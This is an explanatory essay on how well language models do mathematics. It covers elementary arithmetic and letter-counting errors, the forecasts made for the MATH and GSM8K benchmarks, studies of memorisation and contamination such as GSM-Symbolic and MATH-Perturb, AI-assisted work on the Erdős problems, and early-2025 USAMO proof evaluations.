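In 2024, people began sharing screenshots of leading chatbots calling 9.11 larger than 9.9. A model might make this mistake because 11 is larger than 9, or because 9.11 comes after 9.9 in software version numbers and book sections. Screenshots can't show how often the mistake happens, but users have counted the errors on a similar problem, 5.9 = x + 5.11, whose answer is 0.79.

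OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, weeks after the Olympiad golds, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI's GPT-5 rollout is not going smoothly* soon reported that it had failed to solve this equation. But the name "GPT-5" covered several models, and ChatGPT used an automatic router to decide whether a question needed one that reasons before answering. Many users seemed to get one that didn't. A user in *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve* ran the equation 50 times on each model. The chat version, which had neither reasoning nor tools, got it right 4 times. The main GPT-5 model got it right 47 times with reasoning at its lowest setting, and two smaller reasoning models got it right every time.

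Small changes to the prompt also affected the chat version. Its success rate rose from about 10% to about 45% when the user put the same words on one line instead of three. Another user found that it got 5.9 − 5.11 wrong but 5.90 − 5.11 right. The extra zero doesn't change the number's value, but it turns the decimal part into 90, which is larger than 11. The United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* describes a similar experience with 10.9 = x + 10.11 in Microsoft 365, where the result depended on the mode the user chose.

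Language models have difficulty counting letters mainly because they process text as tokens. A common word may be only one or two tokens, so the model doesn't receive its individual letters and must have learned how it is spelled. In 2020, GPT-3 could hardly ever write a word backwards. OpenAI promoted GPT-5 with its high scores on questions from a Harvard–MIT mathematics tournament, but Sherwood News reported that Kieran Healy caught it miscounting letters in "blueberry" on launch day.

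The best-known version of this test asks how many times r appears in "strawberry". According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), the leading models now answer it correctly. In November 2025, though, ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still gave wrong answers to slight variations, including a misspelt "strawberry" with an extra r and a made-up word. The researchers picked these failures from a few attempts, so the examples don't show how often the models fail. They also found signs that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. If so, a right answer is weak evidence that a model can count letters in general.

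Smaller models do much worse. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested open models including LLaMA-3.2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, and found that they scored close to 33%, the rate expected from random guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models nearly always gave the same number, usually 1. Researchers can also easily make such a test too guessable. In the first version of the counting test in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), word length hinted at the answer, since a word needs to be fairly long to contain the same letter three times. Only 2 of 16 models beat a prediction based on the word alone. After the researchers removed this and other shortcuts, 14 did, though the largest margin was about 26 percentage points over a baseline of 40%.

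Average scores can hide rare mistakes on easy problems, so Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, proposed a stricter measure. A model's zero-error horizon is the largest size n at which it solves every problem of size n or smaller. In symbols, if Tₙ is the set of all those problems and C is the set the model gets right, then

ZEH = max{n : Tₙ ⊆ C}

Sato measured the size of a multiplication problem by its larger factor. GPT-5.2 had no tools and was told to answer with only the integer. It got all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 right, but answered 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. It could tell whether the number of ones was even or odd in every string of zeros and ones up to four digits long, but failed on 11000. It also judged a string of 11 brackets to be balanced, which is impossible for an odd number of brackets.

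Enabling reasoning didn't reliably fix the bracket problem. GPT-5.2-Thinking still often labeled an unbalanced string as balanced when Sato tried it through the web interface in January 2026, though Sato doesn't give an exact rate.

These results mean less than the title suggests. One mistake ends the horizon, so a horizon of 126 doesn't show how often GPT-5.2 is wrong on larger products. Sato acknowledges that the measure is unstable and considers this an advantage in an alarm. The horizon also shows differences that an average misses. The Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters both got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but their horizons were 33 and 42. Sato also found that the smallest Qwen model was somewhat more accurate on problems that were common in web text, with a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.04 for the largest. This suggests that larger models rely less on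 having seen the particular problem before.

Reasoning models can also miscount long lists. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested Gemini 3.7 Flash on counting the items in lists, and the model typically wrote about 1,800 tokens of reasoning before answering. Beyond a certain length, it got only 9 of 56 counts right, but the last digit was correct in 49. In 32 of the 47 wrong answers, the count was exactly 100 too low. GPT-5.4 never made this kind of error, though it was tested only on lists of up to 300 items. Getting the last digit right but the hundreds wrong looks a little like the separate paths Anthropic found for addition, but nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

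By the middle of 2026, the best models no longer failed at small sums and almost always got four-digit products right in one go. GPT-5 almost never made the decimal error when it reasoned, even briefly. The remaining errors in tests from late 2025 and 2026 mostly involved keeping exact track of many symbols, as in long lists and rows of brackets, or spelling unfamiliar words. These tests don't cover the strongest models of late 2026, which may no longer make some of these errors.

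### Lack of understanding or uneven reliability?

Marcus and Davis took GPT-3's mistakes as signs that it had learned "correlations between words, and nothing more". The later errors partly support this reading. Anyone who understands decimals knows that 5.9 equals 5.90, and wouldn't change their answer because of a line break. If developers did fix the strawberry question by training models on it, and the models still struggled with a misspelt "strawberry", that also looks more like memorising an answer than learning to count letters.

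The other reading is that the models have real but uneven skills, as people do. An adult who understands multiplication can still get 127 × 82 wrong. Splitting it into 127 × 80 + 127 × 2 gives 10,160 + 254, and forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens column then gives 10,314, which was GPT-5.2's answer. This doesn't prove that the model made that slip, but Sato also interprets similar errors in Qwen2.5 as mistakes in carrying out a method that the model has learned. Few people could do 15,876 multiplications in their heads, many of them with three-digit numbers, without a mistake. As with people, the errors often disappear when the model can write out its working.

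The comparison with people has limits. A person with enough time would almost never misjudge 11 brackets, but GPT-5.2 often did so with reasoning turned on. The prompts a model gets wrong also tend to be no harder for a person than the ones it gets right, so people's sense of which questions are easy is a poor guide to where a model will fail.

On balance, language models seem to be unevenly reliable at mathematics. It's difficult to describe Claude's addition as just word correlations when the same internal feature helps it add two numbers and work out when a journal was published. Whether this amounts to understanding depends on the definition, and without one, the claim that models have no understanding is too vague to assess. But some people inferred from elementary errors that models couldn't do harder mathematics. That inference was testable, and it failed in July 2025, when models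 reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. The elementary errors continued, and GPT-5's chat version, released the next month, couldn't reliably subtract 5.11 from 5.9.

In 2020, Marcus and Davis made a narrower complaint about GPT-3 that has held up better. They pointed out that a better prompt could often get the right answer, but users couldn't know in advance which wording would work. Users still had this problem five years later, when typing 5.9 instead of 5.90 could lead to a wrong answer.

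## How far off were forecasts for school and competition benchmarks?

In 2021, two papers each introduced a mathematics benchmark and estimated how large a language model would have to be to do well on it. Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, a set of competition problems, in March, and Cobbe and colleagues released GSM8K, a set of school word problems, in October. Both estimates were far larger than any model that could be built at the time.

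The best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on MATH solved 6.9% of the problems. For comparison, they gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A computer science PhD student who didn't much like mathematics solved 8. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 and made arithmetic errors on the other two.

### Extending the line

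Both groups assumed that the score rises by a fixed amount each time a model becomes ten times larger. If N is the number of parameters, the adjustable weights in the network, then

score = a + b · log₁₀(N)

where b is the number of percentage points gained per tenfold increase.

A version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4% on MATH, and one with 1.5 billion scored 6.9%. The fifteenfold increase in size added 1.5 points, which is about 1.28 points per tenfold increase (1.5/log₁₀(15)). At that rate, gaining the 33.1 points needed to reach 40% would take about 26 more tenfold increases. Starting from 1.5 billion, that gives roughly 10³⁵ parameters, the figure Hendrycks and colleagues published.

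An estimate based on a line this flat is very sensitive to where the line starts. Leaving out one small model and starting from the next GPT-2 model up, which had 0.3 billion parameters and scored 6.2%, changes the estimate by a factor of ten million, to about 10⁴².

Cobbe and colleagues found a steeper trend. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3 models on about 7,500 school problems with worked solutions. The model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems, and the full GPT-3, with 175 billion, solved about 35%. The score rose roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, and a line through the two scores reaches 80% at about 7 × 10¹⁵ parameters. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that reaching 80% would take 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has.

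"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" (2021) estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math, but called this a naive extrapolation. It also estimated that GPT-3, at its existing size, would probably need at least a hundred times more training data to reach 80%. Like LeCun later, the paper blamed the models' inability to correct their own errors.

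### What forecasters expected

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher who had helped create MATH, paid for a public forecasting contest in August 2021. Entrants predicted the best score a model would have achieved on MATH, without a calculator or other tools, as of 30 June in each of the next four years.

| 30 June | Median forecast | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
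| 2024 | 31% | at least 69.6% |
| 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |

These forecasts looked bold at the time. Steinhardt was surprised that anyone expected more than 50% by 2025. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who entered the contest, also thought the crowd was too optimistic, as did Alexander Wei, then Steinhardt's PhD student (and not the Wei of the chain-of-thought paper). Wei predicted 30% by July 2025. That month Wei, by then at OpenAI, announced that one of its models had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad.

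Minerva, a Google model described by Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, scored 50.3% on MATH, far outside the range to which the crowd of forecasters had given a 90% probability. Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, told a workshop that progress had been much faster than predicted.

The contest's small prizes, and its website's limit on how wide a range forecasters could enter, may have made the miss look worse. But Steinhardt had also paid a well-regarded forecasting group, with no such limit, to predict the best score in 2026. The group's forecast gave only about a 25% chance of a score above the 50.3% that Minerva reached four years before that date.

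The result also depended on timing, because Google released Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts came due. The published record until then was 6.9%, so if Google had waited a day, the crowd's 12.7% would have counted as too high. The old record also understated what existing models could do. OpenAI's latest public model scored 19.1% when Lewkowycz and colleagues gave it the same test.

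### What raised the scores

Minerva had 540 billion parameters, far fewer than 10³⁵. Several changes in method compensated for its smaller size, and researchers measured the effects of most of them separately.

Chain-of-thought prompting came first. Wei and colleagues put eight examples with written steps in the prompt and, with no further training, roughly tripled the GSM8K score of PaLM, the Google model on which Minerva was later based. The method did not help small models. The score of PaLM's 8-billion-parameter version fell from 4.9% to 4.1%, and that of a GPT model with 1.3 billion parameters fell from 2.4% to 0.5%. Small size therefore probably explains much of why Hendrycks and colleagues had found that written steps lowered the MATH score of a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters to 5.3%.

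The new prompt also made the line steeper. From 62 to 540 billion parameters, PaLM's score on GSM8K rose 8.3 points when the examples showed only answers and 27 points when they showed steps. If these trends continued, reaching 80% would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ parameters with answers only and about 3.4 × 10¹² with steps. Lines through two points are crude, but the models and the test were the same, and changing the prompt cut the estimate more than a millionfold.

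The next change was training on mathematical text. Google made Minerva by training PaLM further on web pages and scientific papers full of mathematics, keeping the formulas intact. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored 27.6% on MATH, three times the score of a PaLM model almost nine times its size. The largest model's GSM8K score rose only from 56.5% to 58.8%, perhaps because school word problems contain little notation. Hendrycks and colleagues had already seen a hint that mathematical training could help. After they trained their smallest GPT-2 on a large collection of exercises, it did about as well as a GPT-3 model 130 times larger.

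Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) raised the scores again in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* by having a model solve each problem 40 times and taking the most common answer. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the correct answer can win nearly every vote even when the model is right only 40% of the time, if no single wrong answer comes up often. Voting needs final answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't transfer directly to proofs.

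Cobbe and colleagues had proposed using a verifier, a second model that judges solutions, in the same paper as their 10¹⁶ estimate. They had a fine-tuned model write 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one by whether its final answer was right, and trained the verifier to predict the label. On a new problem, the first model wrote 100 candidates and the verifier picked one. With a verifier, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly beat a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times its size. But choosing from more than 400 candidates made the results worse, apparently because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

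By June 2023 the record on MATH was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt attributed the rise to a larger and better-trained model and, more tentatively, to fine-tuning on the model's own step-by-step solutions that had reached the right answer. A similar technique had raised a GSM8K score from 74% to 82% in 2022. A verifier added about 10 more points on MATH, but the researchers had trained it on data that the contest didn't allow. GPT-4 reached 84.3% that summer when it could run code, but that didn't count either, since a program can solve many AIME problems by trying every possible answer up to 999.

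Reinforcement learning on checkable answers came last. Its effect is clearest in R1-Zero, whose AIME score rose during that training alone. AIME problems are among the hardest in MATH.

The table gives the score before and after each change, where researchers measured both. All of the scores are from older models.

| Date | Change | Test and model | Before | After | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
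| October 2021 | Verifier | GSM8K, GPT-3 | 35% | 55% | Cobbe and colleagues |
| January 2022 | Written steps in the prompt | GSM8K, PaLM | 17.9% | 56.9% | Wei and colleagues |
| March 2022 | Vote among 40 answers | GSM8K, PaLM | 56.5% | 74.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| June 2022 | Training on mathematical text | MATH, PaLM | 8.8% | 33.6% | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| June 2022 | Vote among 64 answers | MATH, Minerva | 33.6% | 50.3% | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
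| 2025 | Reinforcement learning | AIME 2024, R1-Zero | 15.6% | 77.9% | DeepSeek-AI |

### When the tests stopped separating models

GSM8K became too easy first. In December 2023, *TinyGSM* reported 81.5% from a model with only 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write a large set of similar problems with solutions as short Python programs. Training on these raised the small model's score from 44.6% to 68.2%, and adding a verifier raised it to 81.5%. Once a model that small could pass 80%, the test was of little use for measuring the largest ones. Cobbe and colleagues also estimated that up to 2% of the problems contain serious errors, which puts the test's ceiling slightly below 100%.

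MATH lasted about a year longer. *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*, a question Barnett (2021) posted on the forecasting site Metaculus, resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. The crowd's final forecast was 95%, but by then forecasters could look up recent scores. Many developers had switched to MATH-500, a subset of 500 problems, on which the best models soon passed 97%. At that level the sampling error is about 0.8 points, so a one-point lead may be due to chance. Contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data, may also have raised some of these scores.

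Models' scores still differed on harder collections of problems. *MathNet* (2026) gathered 30,676 olympiad-level problems from 47 countries, and in April 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4% on its benchmark while GPT-5 scored 69.3%. Neither is among the strongest models of late 2026.

### Judging the predictions by their wording

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that making models bigger would be impractical "if scaling trends continue", and that progress would probably need new algorithms. They seem to have been right about scale alone. Their line gives 10.2% for a model of PaLM's size, and the largest PaLM scored 8.8% before Google trained it further on mathematics. The comparison is loose because PaLM was trained and prompted differently, but it gives no sign that size alone would have been enough.

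The paper's call for new algorithms also held, if chain-of-thought prompting and voting, which were new methods, count as algorithms. But its conclusion went further and said strong performance would take "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs". Minerva passed 50% with an ordinary transformer, better training text, a prompt with four worked examples and a vote. It's hard to call any of those a conceptual breakthrough, though it's easier to call reinforcement learning one. Models passed 40% within sixteen months, so anyone who took the figure of 10³⁵ parameters as a sign that this was decades away was wrong.

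The estimate by Cobbe and colleagues remains untested, because nobody has built a model with 10¹⁶ parameters and fine-tuned it on 7,500 school problems. *TinyGSM* got past 80% with a model nearly eight million times smaller, but it also used a verifier and much more training data. Cobbe and colleagues had recommended verifiers because fine-tuning scaled so badly, and they didn't predict that models would stay below 80%.

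That defence doesn't apply to the contest forecasts, because they covered any method that obeyed the rules. They were wrong in all four years. The four errors weren't independent, because Minerva's score alone beat the median forecasts for 2022, 2023 and 2024. Alexander Wei's forecast of 30% was further off, and was exceeded three years before its deadline.

Forecasters did better once they had seen Minerva. In July 2022, Steinhardt published a new forecast for the following June, and the actual score fell at the forecast's 41st percentile, slightly below the median. The new forecast also relied on different reasoning. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* noted that the largest Minerva beat one about a ninth of its size by only 7 points, so further gains from size alone seemed to require a much larger model. Steinhardt therefore estimated separately what several other improvements might add.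 Most of those improvements happened, but the list omitted the extra training data that bigger models usually get.

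## How much of the performance is memorised?

GSM8K and MATH have been on the web with their solutions since 2021, and much of the text used to train models comes from the web. Some critics therefore argue that high scores mostly reflect memory of test problems, or close relatives of them, in the training data, and that the models would fail on anything really new. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes models as lacking true mathematical understanding and solving problems only "through a complex pattern matching".

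Memorising can mean three things. A model might recall a particular problem and its answer. It might recall a template, which lets it solve similar problems with new numbers but not ones with a new structure. Or it might apply a known technique to a problem it has never seen, as human mathematicians do all the time. A score is evidence of real, if limited, skill when it comes from reusing techniques, but not when it comes from recalling answers.

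Recall can raise a score a lot. In *Putnam-AXIOM*, Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) collected 522 problems from the Putnam, a hard competition for North American undergraduates, and wrote altered versions of 100 of them. They simulated contamination by giving a model extra training. Its accuracy rose from 23% to 80% on the original problems, but only from 12% to 33% on the altered versions.

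### A fresh copy of GSM8K

Researchers can check whether a model is recalling problems by writing new ones of the same kind. The company Scale AI did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). It had people write 1,205 new school problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models, and matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to GSM8K. When people were shown one new problem mixed with four old ones, they picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Other people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones, so the new set wasn't harder.

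The largest drop in score on the new problems in GSM1k was about 8%, and scores should have fallen much further if the models had only memorised GSM8K. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k, and models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, which dropped 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

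Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve school problems whether or not it has seen the test than that the leading developers had been more careful to keep test problems out of their training data. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and they thought the company was unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on a single case. Lewkowycz and colleagues had found something similar in 2022, when they altered 20 MATH problems that a version of Minerva had solved and saw no clear bias towards the originals.

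### Changed numbers and small kiwis

In October 2024, researchers at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether models relied on recalled templates. They took 100 GSM8K questions, replaced the names and numbers with variables, and generated 50 versions of each. They also made a set with an extra clause in each question that sounded relevant but wasn't. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

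They tested 25 models, including these four:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues saw no sign of formal reasoning in these results. They suggested that current models can't reason logically and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant clause, helped only some of them. But another result doesn't fit their suggestion well. When they added two relevant clauses to the questions, Phi-3.5-mini's score fell from 82.1% to 44.8%, while o1-preview still scored 94%.

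The statistics drew criticism within weeks. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* pointed out that 100 original questions is a small sample. If a model has probability p of answering each of N questions correctly, and the answers are independent, then

variance of the number correct = N · p · (1 − p)

If a model has an 85% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, the standard deviation of its score is about 3.6 points, so any score from about 78 to 92 would be unsurprising. Phi-3-mini's score fell from 85.0% to 80.7%, which is within that range. When the critics tested each model separately, only 3 of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better.

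The new versions also tended to have larger numbers. One original question involved 62 toys, but its template drew the total from between 100 and 500. The critics estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of that question's sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with smaller ones. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost across the whole test, although the estimate comes from one template.

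In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. They argued that someone who understands a school problem should still get it right after a change of names, so it isn't useful to treat each answer as a matter of chance. This is a fair point about names, which don't affect the arithmetic, but a weaker one about numbers. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models with a method that allows for some questions being harder than others. They found a significant change in 8, and larger numbers accounted for half of those.

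The irrelevant clauses, by contrast, lowered every model's score significantly. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) offers another explanation, which is that many such clauses are ambiguous and a sensible reader might think they count. Apple hadn't released its questions, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 945 new clauses in the same style. One stated that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could easily change the total. With all the clauses included, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped almost as much as Apple had found. On the 117 questions whose clauses GPT-5.5 judged truly irrelevant, the scores fell by at most 2 points, which could be chance.

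This rerun excluded 88% of its questions, and a language model may tend to keep the clauses that other language models find easy. Ambiguity also doesn't explain every mistake from 2024. In one of Apple's questions, Liam is buying school supplies at current prices, and the question mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. He should pay $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

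Apple's results were a fair warning about the small models of 2024, many of which often made mistakes when a problem included irrelevant information. The general conclusion about reasoning was too strong even then, and the rerun suggests that newer models can ignore a clause when it's clearly irrelevant.

### Changes that break the method

A model that has memorised a template can still solve a problem when only the numbers change. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote two new versions of each of 279 of the hardest MATH problems. The simple version can be solved in the same way as the original, but the hard version needs a different method even though its wording is almost the same.

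In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are chosen at random to give a presentation, and the task is to find the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter must have sat next to both the first and the third. Only a third of the orders put the middle person second, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this wrong in 10 of 20 attempts, and in some of those it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

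o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the simple versions and 78.5% on the hard ones. GPT-4o's scores were 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%. A much smaller model, MetaMath-13B, looks like a case of plain recall. On problems from MATH's public training set, its score fell from 32.3% to 7.3% after simple changes. On problems from the test set, it had scored only 5.2% to begin with.

Memorisation can't explain all of the drop on the hard versions, because those versions also need more difficult mathematics. After inspecting 20 errors by hand, Huang and colleagues estimated that memorisation caused about 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. These are rough figures from a small sample, but they suggest that even a fairly strong model of the time sometimes applied a familiar method to a problem it no longer fitted.

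The altered Putnam problems are closer to Huang's simple versions. One original asks how many points of a certain kind have coordinates between 0 and 2011, and the answer is 10,053. The altered version replaces 2011 with 4680, which makes the answer 23,398. Both answers equal 5N − 2, where N is the largest coordinate. A model that can derive this formula can solve both problems, but one that has only memorised 10,053 can't solve the altered version.

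Almost every model did worse on the altered problems. For o1-preview, the strongest model they tested, Gulati and colleagues report a relative drop of 46.8% in their summary but 17% in their results, so the size of the effect is unclear. Larger numbers are a less likely explanation for the drop than they were in Apple's test, because 63 of the 100 altered problems differed from the originals only in their wording and variable names.

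### Testing on new contests

Researchers can also test models on new problems instead of altering old ones. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on each competition within hours or a few days of its release, before developers have had time to train on it. Each model attempts every problem four times, and its score is the average. The public leaderboard flags any model that came out after the contest.

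They also used the new contests to check whether models had seen the old ones. Because one year's AIME may be harder than another's, they compared models' scores with those of human contestants in each year. For example, a model whose 2025 score would have placed it in the top 10% of contestants should also place in about the top 10% for 2024. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this comparison predicted, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent contest run by Harvard and MIT students. Contamination had probably inflated many AIME 2024 scores, and it may have affected R1-Zero's 77.9% too.

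Models still did well on the new problems. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% across four final-answer contests from 2025 and beat the top 1% of human contestants on AIME and HMMT. GPT-5 came out months after those contests, which weakens this evidence somewhat. But in February 2025, Balunovic and colleagues had already found that reasoning models did about as well on new contests as their results on old ones suggested.

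New contests can include problems similar to ones already published. Balunovic and colleagues checked the 2025 contests for this using OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web. They found similar problems online for 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and 1 of the 30 in HMMT. Most of these contest problems were easy, and the researchers concluded that the overall results were unaffected. GPT-5's AIME score supports that conclusion. The model averaged 28.5 correct answers out of 30, so even if it had memorised all eight, it must have solved an average of at least 20.5 of the other 22, or 93%.

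### The "solved" Erdős problems of October 2025

With research problems, it can be hard to tell whether an answer is new. The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that lists each one as open or solved. In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University noticed that problem 339 looked too easy to be open and asked ChatGPT, which pointed to a paper containing the solution, as Howlett recounts in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (2026).

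OpenAI's first announcement was accurate. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bubeck wrote on 12 October that GPT-5 had "solved" the problem by finding that it had been solved 20 years earlier. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used GPT-5 to find solutions to nine more problems and partial results on eleven others. Sellke described the ten solved problems as "listed as open". But Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom hadn't known about, and Weil deleted the post.

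Some of the reaction then went too far the other way. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet". The model had found no new solutions, but some of the searches took mathematical skill. For example, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the paper that settles problem 515 mentions neither Erdős nor the problem, and proves a more general result in different terms.

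For problem 750, GPT-5 had to add a step. Erdős asked about networks in which every set of m points contains nearly m/2 points with no links between them. The paper GPT-5 found showed that nearly all of the m points can be split into two groups with no links inside either group. GPT-5 pointed out that the larger group must contain at least half of those points, which partially answers Erdős's question. The deduction is easy, but an ordinary search engine couldn't have made it.

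In these cases the users had asked GPT-5 to search the web, so they could see its sources. The same report describes a case in which they couldn't. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several faulty arguments for a wrong answer, it produced an elegant and correct proof of a key part of the solution. They later learned that Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, had posted the same proof almost three years earlier. GPT-5 hadn't mentioned Alon, though it found his paper when they asked again. The faulty attempts suggest that GPT-5 wasn't just reciting the proof, but the conversation doesn't show whether it had memorised Alon's idea or found it independently.

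After the October episode, people checked more carefully for earlier solutions. Bloom, Tao and others began posting literature searches that had found no solution on the website, as evidence that a problem was probably still open. But mistakes continued. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that a model had solved problem 333 on its own. Within hours, another user found that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

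Users of the site also keep a register that separates new solutions from rediscoveries. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) summarises its entries up to June 2026. In 57 cases, AI had produced a result with little human help and nobody had found comparable earlier work. In another 24, people later found comparable earlier work, so about 30% of the 81 results that first looked new and mostly unaided had some precedent. Another 77 cases were literature searches from the start.

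Experts can disagree about which results are new. Google DeepMind tested its Gemini model on the open problems in January 2026. *From Solvers to Research* credits the model with five apparently new solutions and eight rediscoveries, while Quanta Magazine reports four and nine. Some of the 57 may also turn out to have precedents, and *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) gives the same warning about AI-assisted solutions to open problems in general.

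### What memory can't supply

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. It couldn't have recalled the disproof, since nobody had written one down. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, so repeating the accepted view would have given the wrong answer. The model probably didn't follow a memorised template either, because the disproof relied on ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem.

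Reuse of known techniques explains much more of the record. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which Bloom co-wrote, notes that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known methods. It names the unit distance problem and two others as exceptions. Castelvecchi also reported in May 2026 that AI systems were still mostly reworking techniques from the literature. A critic could reasonably argue that models have been trained on more techniques than any one person knows, and that they often succeed by trying them on problems few people had worked on.

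This is a much weaker claim than the critics' original claim that models would fail on anything new. Mirzadeh and colleagues themselves defined logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal, and stressed novelty to rule out memorised solutions. By that definition, a model that correctly proves an open result has reasoned, even if every technique in the proof was already known.

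## What did the early-2025 tests of proof writing find?

On 19 and 20 March 2025, some of the best high-school mathematicians in the United States took the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has six problems that each require a full proof. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the problems to leading reasoning models within hours of their release, so the problems were almost certainly not in the models' training data. The best of these models did about as well as top human contestants on final-answer contests such as the AIME, but none of the first six tested scored above 5% on the USAMO.

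### Six problems, 42 points

Each model attempted each problem four times. The researchers instructed it to include every step and warned that stating the result wouldn't be enough. They anonymised the solutions and gave them to four graders, all of whom had been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of selection for one. The USAMO doesn't publish marking schemes, so the graders wrote their own. Two graders independently marked each solution from 0 to 7, with partial credit for real progress.

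Petrov and colleagues later added five more models. The scores are averages over the four attempts.

| Model | Tested | Score out of 42 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First round | 2.0 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | First round | 1.8 | 4.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First round | 1.5 | 3.6% |
| QwQ-32B | First round | 1.2 | 2.9% |
| o1-pro | First round | 1.2 | 2.9% |
| o3-mini | First round | 0.9 | 2.1% |
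| DeepSeek-R1, May version | Later | 12.6 | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Later | 10.3 | 24.5% |
| o3 | Later | 9.1 | 21.7% |
| o4-mini | Later | 8.0 | 19.0% |
| Grok 3 | Later | 2.0 | 4.8% |

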